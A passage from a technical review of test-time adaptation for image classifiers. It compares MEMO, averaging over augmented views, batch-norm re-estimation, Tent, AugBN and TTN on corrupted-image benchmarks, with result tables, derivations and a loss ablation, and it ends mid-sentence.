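Because this network has no batch-norm statistics to re-estimate, the comparison is cleaner than those on ImageNet-C. MEMO and the unadapted network both predict from the original image, so the 2.9-point difference between them comes entirely from the gradient step. Averaging differs from the unadapted network only in its readout, and that change removes 2.6 points. The remaining 0.3-point difference between averaging and MEMO reflects both the gradient step and the change of readout.

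The table shows the mean error over the 15 corruptions at each severity, calculated from the published results. The top row gives the error on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

| Severity | Unadapted (%) | Plain averaging (%) | MEMO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 9.2 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 14.9 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.7 |
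| 5 | 32.7 | 30.4 | 29.7 |

Averaging reduces error by 1.9 points even on uncorrupted images, so much of its benefit on mildly corrupted images probably has little to do with the corruption.

MEMO's lead over averaging grows from 0.1 points at severity 1 to 0.7 at severity 5. Defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur and contrast account for about three-quarters of the lead. On the other eleven corruptions, MEMO leads by an average of 0.1 points.

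### How averaging turns from help to harm

On those four corruptions, averaging reduces error or leaves it unchanged at low severity and increases it at high severity. Each cell gives the percentage error of the unadapted network, averaging and MEMO, in that order.

| Severity | Defocus blur | Motion blur | Zoom blur | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 / 7.3 / 7.4 | 11.8 / 10.8 / 10.4 | 12.8 / 12.5 / 12.1 | 9.6 / 7.7 / 7.5 |
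| 2 | 9.7 / 8.5 / 8.4 | 15.3 / 15.3 / 14.6 | 13.8 / 13.7 / 13.0 | 11.6 / 10.0 / 9.6 |
| 3 | 11.5 / 11.3 / 10.8 | 20.0 / 20.7 / 19.8 | 16.6 / 16.7 / 16.1 | 13.6 / 12.5 / 11.7 |
| 4 | 14.8 / 15.4 / 14.7 | 19.9 / 20.9 / 20.0 | 18.7 / 20.2 / 19.2 | 16.8 / 16.8 / 15.2 |
| 5 | 24.1 / 28.3 / 26.4 | 24.5 / 26.3 / 25.1 | 24.1 / 26.3 / 25.0 | 29.7 / 32.9 / 28.3 |

The change with severity is clearest for defocus blur. At severity 1, the unadapted network's error is 9.2% and averaging lowers it to 7.3%, both the same as on undamaged images. The benefit is almost gone by severity 3, and at severity 5 averaging raises the error by 4.2 points. Each condition has 10,000 images, so a 4.2-point change is far larger than chance would produce, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points in a single cell is not meaningful.

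Averaging raised the error in 9 of the 75 conditions, and all nine are in this table. MEMO raised it in five: defocus blur at severity 5, and motion and zoom blur at severities 4 and 5. The gradient step must have caused these increases, presumably by moving the prediction on the original image towards wrong predictions on the views. Under severe defocus, MEMO raised the error by 2.3 points, a little over half as much as averaging did. Under severe contrast, MEMO lowered the error by 1.4 points, while averaging raised it by 3.2.

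On noise, by contrast, the two methods are best regarded as equal. Averaging did at least as well as MEMO on all three types of noise at every severity, but its lead was never more than 0.4 points. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, for example, averaging lowered the error from 48.4% to 43.4% and MEMO lowered it to 43.5%.

Averaged over the five severities, MEMO outperforms the unadapted network on every corruption type, but not at every individual severity. On noise, it does not consistently outperform averaging predictions over augmented images. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe MEMO's improvement over the baselines as consistent across all corruption types.

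### A possible reason why blur and noise differ

One hypothesis is that AugMix views remove detail that blur has already reduced. AugMix blends in shifted or rotated copies of the image, so fine edges no longer line up. A sharp photograph can lose some detail and stay recognisable, but a heavily blurred one that is only 32 pixels wide has little detail left to lose. Low contrast may cause a similar problem, because neighbouring regions then differ only slightly in brightness and AugMix's posterisation can merge them.

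The same blending could help with noise. Suppose that the original has a weight of one half, that three differently shifted copies have a weight of one sixth each, and that the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in the others. The variance of the noise in the blended picture is then

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

of the original variance, and its standard deviation falls by about 42%. The real reduction will usually be smaller, because some of AugMix's operations change only the colours and leave the noise where it was. Still, a blended view of a noisy picture might be easier to classify than its distortions suggest.

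Some other results fit this explanation. Pixelation also destroys fine detail, and averaging helped less as it worsened, with the benefit falling from 3.9 points at severity 3 to 0.5 at severity 5. Frosted-glass blur fits less well, since averaging lowered the error at every severity, including from 47.7% to 44.7% at the highest. That corruption scrambles neighbouring pixels as well as smoothing them, so it may behave partly like noise. But this is an explanation after the fact, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it, for example by averaging over more mildly augmented views of the blurred images.

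Work on choosing views gives it indirect support. Kim, Kim and Kim, in *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation*, trained a small network to predict which of twelve versions of a picture a classifier would handle best. The versions included rotations, zooms, several degrees of sharpening or softening, and the unchanged picture. They tested it on CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same corruptions to pictures from 100 classes. For a classifier trained with AugMix, the mean errors were:

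| Versions used | Mean error on CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged picture | 36.15 |
| One random version | 41.59 |
| Average of four random versions | 35.94 |
| One chosen version | 33.15 |

Averaging predictions over four randomly augmented versions of an image did little more than offset the harm from using a single random version, and using one well-chosen version worked better than averaging all four.

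Kim and colleagues then trained the selecting network on blur alone. With one version chosen for each picture, the same classifier's mean error on the four blur corruptions fell from 33.0% to 30.5%. The error of a classifier trained with Fast AutoAugment, another augmentation scheme, fell from 44.0% to 34.9%. Altering a blurred picture can therefore help if the alteration suits the blur. AugMix is poorly suited to this because it includes no sharpening. The selecting network was trained on the same kinds of blur used in the test, so a user who does not know the corruption in advance could not expect gains this large.

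Enomoto, Busto and Eda (2022), in *Dynamic Test-Time Augmentation via Differentiable Functions*, trained a network to blend altered copies of an image into one that a classifier recognises more easily. In the examples they show, it sharpened a blurred image and smoothed a noisy one. They expect sharpening to work wherever blur is common, but they did not measure its effect on blur separately.

There is also evidence that extra distortion does not always hurt. In *Greedy Policy Search*, Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) chose image alterations one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved the averaged prediction on clean validation images. They then applied these alterations to corrupted images and averaged the predictions. The table gives the mean error over CIFAR-10-C, with 100 views for both kinds of averaging.

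| Network | No averaging (%) | Crops and mirror images (%) | Searched views (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| VGG | 11.7 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| WideResNet | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.7 |

The searched views are much more distorted than the crops, and Molchanov and colleagues call the searched views' advantage on already corrupted images somewhat counter-intuitive. On ImageNet-C, too, averaging predictions over 20 searched views lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 68.7 to 67.3, while averaging over crops and mirror images raised it to 70.1.

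The likely reason is that these CIFAR networks had seen strong, varied distortions throughout a very long training run, whereas the ResNet-26 in the MEMO experiments had seen only crops and mirror images. The CIFAR networks probably lose less accuracy on distorted views, so averaging has less lost accuracy to recover. These results show that strong views can help overall, but they are means over all 75 conditions. Accuracy may still fall under some corruptions, as it did for the ResNet-26 under severe blur even though its mean improved.

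### Batch adaptation on the same conditions

Guha Majumdar and Saha tested a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer batch-normalised network with unusually wide layers. They replaced the stored normalisation statistics entirely with those of each batch of 200 images. They restored the original network before each condition and ran Tent online within it.

Batch-norm re-estimation and Tent produced much larger gains than averaging or MEMO did on the ResNet-26. At severity 5, accuracy rose from 56.49% to 79.56% with re-estimation and to 81.42% with Tent. At severity 1, it rose from 86.90% to 90.37% and 90.87%, respectively. The hardest condition was impulse noise at severity 5, where the unadapted network classified 27.1% of the images correctly. Re-estimation raised that to 63.7% and Tent to 67.0%.

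The next table compares the gains by corruption group, in percentage points averaged over all five severities. The averaging and MEMO columns come from the ResNet-26, and the other two come from the WideResNet.

| Group | Plain averaging | MEMO | Batch-norm re-estimation | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5.3 | 5.2 | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| Blur | 0.6 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Weather | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
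| Digital | 2.6 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 8.4 |

All four methods gain most on noise. They differ most on blur, which is the second-best corruption group for the batch methods and by far the worst for averaging and MEMO. New batch statistics can correct for part of a shared blur without altering the images any further.

The sizes of the gains are harder to compare, because the WideResNet had more lost accuracy to recover. It was slightly more accurate than the ResNet-26 at severity 1, but 10.8 points less accurate at severity 5. On the strongest impulse noise, the ResNet-26 classified 49.7% of the images correctly without any help, 22.6 points more than the WideResNet. Part of the batch methods' gain was therefore accuracy that the ResNet-26 already had. The stored batch statistics may explain the WideResNet's weakness, but the two networks also differ in size and training.

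Tent's advantage over re-estimation was modest, but it was ahead on average at all five severities and in all four groups. Guha Majumdar and Saha warn against relying on the ranking because the 95% confidence intervals for the mean gain overlap (9.4 to 15.1 points for re-estimation and 10.3 to 16.3 for Tent). Their warning is too cautious, because the intervals are wide mainly due to some corruptions leaving more room for improvement than others. This affects both methods alike, so the relevant quantity is the difference between them on the same condition.

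### Where batch adaptation hurts

Re-estimation lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, fog at severities 1 and 2, and contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Tent lowered it in six, the same conditions except fog at severity 2. The unadapted network already correctly classified at least 90% of the images in these conditions.

The losses were small. Under the mildest brightness change, re-estimation lost 0.79 points and Tent lost 1.14. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that entropy minimisation has little to improve when predictions are already confident and correct, and may overshoot. They regard re-estimation as close to harmless in such cases. However, re-estimation alone accounts for about 70% of Tent's loss on mild brightness, which suggests that changing the statistics contributes more to the loss than entropy minimisation does. As on ImageNet-A,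 replacing the stored statistics probably adds sampling noise and corrects little. Keeping part of the stored statistics should reduce the loss, but the experiment tested only full replacement.

The study also tested EATA, which adds filters to Tent, and it performed almost exactly like re-estimation, with a mean difference of 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's filtering. The threshold of the redundancy filter probably explains most of it, so the result reflects that setting more than EATA itself. The filter skips a picture when its class probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 to a running average of earlier predictions. With ten classes, any prediction has a similarity of at least 0.32 to an even spread over the classes. Once the running average covers the classes roughly evenly, the filter rejects every picture and the gradient steps stop.

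### Opposite ends of the severity scale

Batch adaptation did not hurt the WideResNet on any of the nine conditions where averaging hurt the ResNet-26. On contrast and defocus blur, the batch methods lost accuracy on the mildest versions and gained on the strongest, while averaging did the reverse.

On the seven mild conditions where re-estimation lowered accuracy, averaging removed 17% to 24% of the ResNet-26's errors. The two approaches might therefore complement each other. For instance, a system could average when the batch statistics are close to the stored ones and adapt when they are not, though neither experiment tried such a rule.

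The two sets of results also cannot show which method is better on a given condition. Guha Majumdar and Saha did not test averaging, and Zhang and colleagues did not test batch methods on CIFAR-10-C. The networks differ in normalisation, size and starting accuracy, and the batch methods processed 200 pictures at once. The network also strongly affects which conditions are hard. At severity 5 contrast, the group-normalised ResNet-26 classified 70.3% of the pictures correctly, but a batch-normalised ResNet-26 in the *SITA* experiments classified only 18.5% correctly.

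Those experiments help to separate the effect of altering copies of an image from the effect of predicting on them, because *SITA* uses the copies only to compute its batch-norm statistics. The table shows *SITA*'s accuracy at severity 5 on the four corruptions where averaging failed and on two where *SITA* lowered accuracy.

| Corruption | Unadapted (%) | Single-image batch-norm re-estimation (%) | SITA (%) |
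|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 62.2 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Motion blur | 68.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| Zoom blur | 72.0 | 75.4 | 80.6 |
| Contrast | 18.5 | 21.1 | 57.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 78.8 | 79.1 | 76.1 |
| JPEG compression | 81.3 | 81.5 | 76.4 |

Altered copies of a badly blurred picture can apparently help when the network does not have to classify them. The copies were made with colour changes, rotations and reflections instead of AugMix, so the choice of alterations may explain part of the difference from averaging. At severity 1, *SITA* lost at most 0.1 points on any corruption, which suggests that the harm on mild conditions is avoidable. It kept 90% of the weight on the stored statistics at severities 1 to 3 and 70% at severities 4 and 5. A user who does not know the severity would have to choose the weight some other way.

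## Experiments on re-estimating batch-norm statistics

In the *SITA* experiments, augmented copies of an image helped only by changing the batch-norm statistics, which unaugmented test images can also change. Most experiments on re-estimating these statistics use unaugmented images and no gradient step, so they show the effect of the new statistics alone.

### Why corruptions shift the statistics

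A filter in the first layer of an image network computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, $z = \sum_k w_k x_k$. Simple corruptions change the mean and variance of $z$. Brightening every pixel by $b$ shifts the mean by $b\sum_k w_k$. Scaling every pixel by $c$, which approximates a loss of contrast, multiplies the mean by $c$ and the variance by $c^2$. Independent noise of variance $s^2$ in each pixel adds $s^2\sum_k w_k^2$ to the variance. Blur softens edges, which lowers the variance for filters that respond to edges.

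These changes spread to later layers. After normalisation, most of these networks set negative values to zero. If the normalised signal follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the result averages 0.40. If noise has quadrupled the variance and the layer still uses the stored variance, the average rises to 0.80, and the next layer's input has the wrong mean as well as the wrong variance.

New statistics exactly undo any change of the form $z' = az + b$ with positive $a$. The new mean is $a\mu + b$ and the new standard deviation is $a\sigma$, so

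$$\frac{z' - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and later layers receive the values they would have received from the clean picture. Noise does not have this form. When noise quadruples the variance, new statistics bring it back to 1, but three quarters of what remains is noise. The signal has the right size again, but the noise still hides part of the detail.

In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how noise shifts the batch-norm statistics at one randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50. Two clean batches of different pictures had similar statistics, while a clean batch and a noisy one differed more, even when they showed the same pictures. Noise also made the network's internal features less similar to those of clean pictures, and re-estimating the statistics brought them closer again at all five severities.

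Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between stored and test statistics predicts error well within each group of corruptions. They also tested clean photographs on networks that used statistics from corrupted images. With statistics from noisy images, ResNet-50 misclassified 93.6% of clean photographs, compared with its usual 23.9%. The statistics are therefore specific to a corruption, and using the wrong ones can greatly increase a good network's error.

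### Gains on ImageNet-C

The method comes from domain adaptation, where an earlier version was called AdaBN. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues, Nado and colleagues, and Benz and colleagues each applied it to corrupted photographs. The table shows some of Schneider and colleagues' results as mCE. For batches of eight images, they mixed test and stored statistics and chose the prior weight $N$ on the reserved corruptions. For the last column, they discarded the stored statistics and computed new ones from all 50,000 images for the standard network and from 4,096 for the others.

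| Network and training | Unadapted | 8 images | 4,096 or more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, stylised images | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial noise | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment+AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment+AugMix | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

Training with AugMix hardly reduces the benefit of re-estimation, so the two seem to correct largely different errors. Schneider and colleagues also tested 25 standard networks from a public library, including DenseNets and small networks for mobile phones. All of them improved, typically by about 10 mCE points.

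The standard ResNet-50 improved under every type of corruption. Its error fell from 73.3% to 58.4% on noise, from 54.4% to 41.5% on digital corruptions, from 53.9% to 43.8% on weather and from 64.9% to 55.7% on blur. It still misclassified more than half of the noisy images, as one would expect if new statistics correct the size of the signal but cannot remove the noise.

In an independent check, Benz and colleagues drew 32 images for each corruption and severity, computed the statistics once, and used them for all predictions, so the prediction for an image did not depend on the other images in its batch. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 64.9, close to the 64.5 that Schneider and colleagues measured with 32 images and almost no weight on the stored values.

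Nado and colleagues reported an mCE of 60.28 with re-estimation, without changing how the network was trained. Re-estimation also improved calibration under corruption, whereas MEMO made it worse in later tests. Combining re-estimation with deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, worked better than either method alone. This suggests that the gains from averaging and re-estimation can add up, although separately trained networks make more varied errors than one network does on several views of an image.

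### How many images it takes

Schneider and colleagues varied the number of test images $n$ and the prior weight $N$, which sets how many images the stored statistics count as. The table gives the mCE of the standard ResNet-50, which is 76.7 without adaptation.

| Test images $n$ | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=32$ | $N=64$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
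| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 61.9 |

The prior weight matters most when images are scarce. With one image, changing $N$ from 1 to 16 turns a large loss into a gain of 5.3 points. With 512 images, $N$ makes almost no difference. A small number of images gives most of the benefit. Using 32 images with $N = 64$ gives a score of 62.2, the same as using all 50,000 images and discarding the stored values.

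Sampling noise is only one reason a single image is not enough to re-estimate batch-norm statistics. If a layer uses only that image's statistics, each filter's output has the same mean and variance for every image. This removes information about how strongly the filter responded overall, which helps identify the object. In *SITA*, fully replacing the training statistics with those of a single image reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on severity 5 of ImageNet-C from 20.5% to 0.3%.

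The best mixture also depends on the number of images. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the best weight on the test statistics was about 6% for one image, 20% for eight and a third for 32. *TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, where the best weight was 10% for one or two images, 20% for four and 30% for 16 or more. By contrast, *SPeaR* reports that an equal mix was best for every batch size from 4 to 256. But it tried only weights of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and its method also adapts other parts of the network, so the results are not directly comparable.

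Several later methods collect statistics over time, so they can process images one at a time without relying on a single image's statistics. Schneider and colleagues had already noted that a running average over past test images nearly matches adaptation to the full set, even at batch size one. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes MixNorm, which estimates statistics for each image and refines them with such an average. Because of this average, MixNorm is an online method and needs a stream in which the corruption stays reasonably stable.

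Evaluation practice has also changed. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) treats normalising with the evaluation batch as a form of adaptation. Its main protocol forbids this for all methods, and all methods use the same normalisation statistics in every comparison, a control that the MEMO comparison lacked.

### Correcting a shift adds estimation noise

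The role of $N$ is easiest to see for the mean of a single filter. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the true test mean and the stored one, $\sigma^2$ the variance between images, and $w$ the weight on the mean of $n$ independent test images. The expected squared error of the mixed mean is

$$(1-w)^2\,\delta^2 + w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first term is the uncorrected part of the shift, and the second is estimation noise. Their sum is smallest when $w = \delta^2/(\delta^2 + \sigma^2/n)$, which corresponds to $N = \sigma^2/\delta^2$. The best $N$ is 16 if the corruption moves the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation, and 4 if it moves the mean by half a standard deviation.

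Schneider and colleagues derived bounds for a fuller version that includes the variance, and found that these bounds match the general shape of their measurements. The simple version wrongly implies that the best $N$ is the same for every batch size and that the weight on the test values should approach 100% as the batch grows. In the measurements, the best $N$ rose with the batch size, and even with 200 images, Lim and colleagues found that a weight of 30% gave an error of 12.1%, against 14.5% for full replacement. Estimation noise is therefore not the only reason to keep some of the stored values. Another may be that full correction shrinks the useful part of a noisy signal along with the noise.

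Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove exactly when correction becomes worthwhile in a simple model. A classifier uses one number to choose between two equally common classes. In training, the values for the two classes are normally distributed with means $-\mu$ and $+\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the best threshold is zero. At test time, every value shifts by $\delta$. The threshold can either stay at zero or be recentred on the mean of $n$ unlabelled test values.

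Keeping the threshold gives the error rate

$$R_{\text{keep}}(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\big((\delta-\mu)/\sigma\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\big((-\delta-\mu)/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. This error grows steadily with the size of the shift. Recentring cancels the shift whatever its size, so its error depends only on how accurately $n$ values determine the mean. With no shift, recentring is worse because it moves a threshold that was already right. The two error curves therefore cross at exactly one shift size for each $n$:

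$$\delta_c(n) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Below this critical shift, keeping the stored threshold is better. Above it, recentring is better. Four times as many images halve the critical shift.

With $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 16$, recentring has an error of 4.0% at every shift. Keeping the threshold has an error of 2.3% with no shift, 3.7% at a shift of 0.5 and 8.0% at a shift of 1. The two errors are equal at a shift of about 0.57, or about 0.28 with 64 images. Four fifths of the variance in the estimated mean comes from $\mu^2$, because batches can happen to contain more of one class than the other. Mixing the two options by placing the threshold halfway between them gives an error of roughly 3% at the crossing point, lower than either option alone.

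The theorem assumes that the class proportions stay the same. Jhawar and Wang also show that when only the proportions change, recentring always hurts, even with unlimited data. Suppose the positive class in the example rises from 50% to 75% of cases. The overall mean moves to 1, just as it would under a true shift of 1, so the two cases are indistinguishable from the mean alone. Recentring on that mean raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%, whereas under a true shift it would lower the error from 8.0% to 2.3%.

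The formula cannot give a critical severity for a real network, because a ResNet-50 has about 26,500 normalised channels, each with its own shift, and batch normalisation corrects variances as well as means. But it predicts that re-estimation will hurt when the shift is small, and will hurt more with fewer images. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Lim and colleagues measured an error of 4.9% with the stored statistics, 6.4% with statistics from 200 test images and 17.7% with statistics from four. The small losses that Guha Majumdar and Saha found on mild brightness and fog are also consistent with this prediction.

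### Shifts and networks that do not benefit

On other test sets, Schneider and colleagues found gains only where the images share a common difference from the training set. Re-estimation gave no gain on ordinary ImageNet photographs or on ImageNet-V2, whose collectors tried to reproduce the original selection. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. On ImageNet-R it fell from 63.8% to 59.9%, but this took more than 32 images when the stored statistics were not used. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet-C corruptions together, the benefit almost disappeared.

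The clearest failure was on ImageNet-A, where the error stayed above 99%. This result alone means little because the set consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, but batch re-estimation also harmed most of the stronger networks in the MEMO paper. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the main problem in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet is the features the network relies on, which new statistics can rescale but not replace.

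Nado and colleagues likewise found that re-estimation worked less well on natural shifts than on artificial corruptions, and that results with pretrained networks were mixed. Schneider and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C show that the benefit can disappear. The first three rows use ResNeXt-101, and the others use networks pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images with SimCLRv2.

| Network | Unadapted mCE | Re-estimated mCE |
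|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| Same size, 3.5 billion Instagram images | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Larger, 3.5 billion Instagram images | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| SimCLRv2, ResNet-50 | 72.4 | 68.0 |
| SimCLRv2, ResNet-101 | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| SimCLRv2, ResNet-152 | 63.7 | 64.2 |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that very large training sets can remove much of the shift in the statistics. The first two rows, which compare networks of the same size, support this. But the amount of data is not the whole explanation, because the benefit also shrank and turned into a small loss as the SimCLRv2 networks grew, and those networks did not have billions of extra images.

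### AugBN: views without averaged predictions

*SITA*'s method, AugBN, computes batch-norm statistics from one image and altered copies of it, then mixes these statistics with the stored ones. The classification experiments used two copies, which together had the same weight as the original.

*SITA* compares AugBN with plain averaging of predictions over the same kinds of augmented copies and with single-image batch-norm re-estimation at $N = 16$. All methods reset after each image. The figures are accuracies, measured at severity 5 on the corrupted sets.

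| Method | CIFAR-10-C (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 61.4 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 35.4 |
| Plain averaging | 61.3 | 20.5 | 0.6 | 35.2 |
| Single-image re-estimation | 65.1 | 24.5 | 0.9 | 38.4 |
| AugBN, fixed weight | 71.8 | 25.0 | 1.1 | 39.5 |
| AugBN, weight chosen per image | 73.1 | 25.5 | 1.1 | 40.3 |

Averaging had almost no effect, even on ImageNet-R, where averaging over AugMix views helped every network in the MEMO paper. The views here included upside-down copies and colour changes, which may explain the difference. But copies too altered to improve the averaged prediction can still provide useful statistics.

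It is less clear how much the copies themselves contribute. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, AugBN gave the test statistics a weight of 30%, while single-image re-estimation gave them about 6%. AugBN's lead was 0.8 percentage points at severity 3, where it used a weight of 10%, and 3.1 points at severity 4, where it used 30%. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the larger weight. However, *SITA* reports that more copies improved accuracy and made it less sensitive to the weight, so the copies probably contribute something.

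On ImageNet-C, AugBN led single-image re-estimation by 0.5 points or less at four of the five severities, and by 3.6 points at severity 3. Single-image re-estimation gained nothing at severity 3, which looks like an anomaly because it gained 2.4 points at severity 2 and 4.0 at severity 4. Two extra copies seem to add little for large photographs, which already give each layer many positions to average over.

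The method in the last row of the table runs the network on each image with eight different weights instead of one fixed weight, keeps the three predictions with the lowest entropy and takes a majority vote among them. For most clean images, the lowest-entropy prediction used only the stored statistics, while for low-contrast images it shifted towards an equal mix of stored and re-estimated statistics. This suggests that entropy can roughly indicate, without labels, whether an image needs correction.

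The paper compares AugBN with MEMO's published results, which come from different networks. On ImageNet-C, MEMO raised accuracy by 6.2 points, from 18.0% to 24.2%, while AugBN with the chosen weight raised it by 5.0, from 20.5% to 25.5%. On CIFAR-10-C, MEMO gained 3.0 points and AugBN gained 11.7, but MEMO's network used group normalisation and started 5.9 points higher. These figures do not show which method is more accurate, but AugBN, unlike MEMO, needs no backward pass.

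### TTN: a separate weight for each channel

The methods so far use one mixing weight throughout the network. Lim and colleagues learn a separate weight for every channel in every layer. They do this after ordinary training and before any test image arrives:

1. Run labelled training images and altered copies of them through the network, and compare the gradients for each channel's scale and shift.
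2. Give the test statistics a larger starting weight in channels where the gradients differ more, since these channels are more sensitive to a change in the images.
3. Tune the weights to classify altered training images correctly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values. The rest of the network stays fixed.

The learned weights were largest in the early layers and fell towards the end of the network. Lim and colleagues argue that early layers respond more to style and later layers more to content. The *SITA* experiments are consistent with this, since using AugBN only in the first group of layers worked better than using it in all the other layers.

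The table shows the error on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 for a WideResNet whose error without adaptation is 18.3%. Schneider and colleagues' mixture used the $N$ they recommended for each batch size.

| Batch size | Full replacement (%) | Schneider and colleagues' mixture (%) | TTN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 14.5 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 35.7 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
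| 1 | 90.0 | 16.1 | 18.0 |

The simple mixture accounts for most of the improvement over full replacement. Learning separate weights lowers the error by a further 0.5 to 0.8 points for batches of four or more, but does worse than the simple mixture with one image. On CIFAR-100-C, TTN with one image raised the error from 46.8% to 57.7%, while the simple mixture lowered it to 44.0%. Lim and colleagues tuned the weights on batches of 200 and kept them fixed at test time, so TTN gives the statistics of a single image too much weight. Multiplying all the weights by 0.4 lowered the one-image error on CIFAR-10-C to 15.2%, but raised the error for batches of 200 to 13.2%.

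On ImageNet-C, TTN had a lower error than the simple mixture at every batch size (72.2% against 77.9% for batches of 64). However, the unadapted ResNet-50 in that experiment had an error of 93.3%, far above the 79.5% to 82.1% in other papers, so the size of these gains may not carry over to a standard network. TTN also needs labelled training data, so someone who has only the finished network cannot use it.

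### Networks without batch normalisation

All these methods require batch-norm layers. Standard vision transformers use layer normalisation instead, so they have no stored statistics to replace. The results in this section therefore cannot show whether they would benefit more from averaging or from adaptation.

Networks trained without batch normalisation are still vulnerable to corruption. Schneider and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with group normalisation and another with Fixup, a way of setting initial weights that makes normalisation unnecessary. Their mCEs were 72.4 and 72.0, better than the batch-norm network's 76.7 without adaptation but much worse than its 62.2 after re-estimation. Schneider and colleagues infer that corruptions also shift the internal signals of these two networks, which have no stored mean and variance that could be used to correct the shift.

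## Ablations: which part produces the gain

MEMO combines re-estimated statistics, augmented views, an entropy loss and a prediction on the original image. An ablation removes or replaces one part to measure its effect. Zhang and colleagues ablated MEMO's loss and views, and two 2026 studies of CLIP varied the parts of similar methods one at a time.

### Changing the loss

Marginal entropy is the sum of the views' mean entropy and their disagreement. To test whether the disagreement term matters, Zhang and colleagues replaced marginal entropy with the mean of the views' own entropies, which ignores whether the views agree. They also tried pairwise cross-entropy, which compares the prediction for each view with the prediction for every other view:

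$$\ell_{\text{PCE}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(-\sum_c p_{ic}\log p_{jc}\Big)$$

The table gives mCE for ImageNet-C and percentage error rates for the other sets. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of ordinary photographs from the CIFAR-10 classes.

| Test set | Network | Unadapted | Marginal entropy (MEMO) | Views' own entropies | Pairwise cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
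| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-26 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | ResNet-26 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-26 | 22.5 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet-C | RVT*-small | 49.4 | 40.6 | 41.2 | – |
| ImageNet-R | RVT*-small | 52.3 | 43.8 | 44.2 | – |
| ImageNet-A | RVT*-small | 73.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 | – |

Minimizing each view's entropy separately, without rewarding agreement between views, keeps 86% of MEMO's gain on CIFAR-10-C, 93% on ImageNet-C and 95% on ImageNet-R, and does very slightly better than MEMO on ImageNet-A. Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate and other settings chosen for marginal entropy, so tuning them for this version might close some of the remaining gap.

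The result fits the three-class example, where disagreement made up only 2% of the marginal entropy. *R-TPT* (2025) argues that the disagreement term also has a minimal effect with CLIP when a method keeps only the most confident views of an ordinary picture, because the predictions for those views differ little. *R-TPT* drops the term to defend against deliberately manipulated pictures.

Zhang and colleagues describe pairwise cross-entropy as a loss that encourages agreement but not confidence. That description is mistaken, because each cross-entropy includes the entropy of one of the two predictions:

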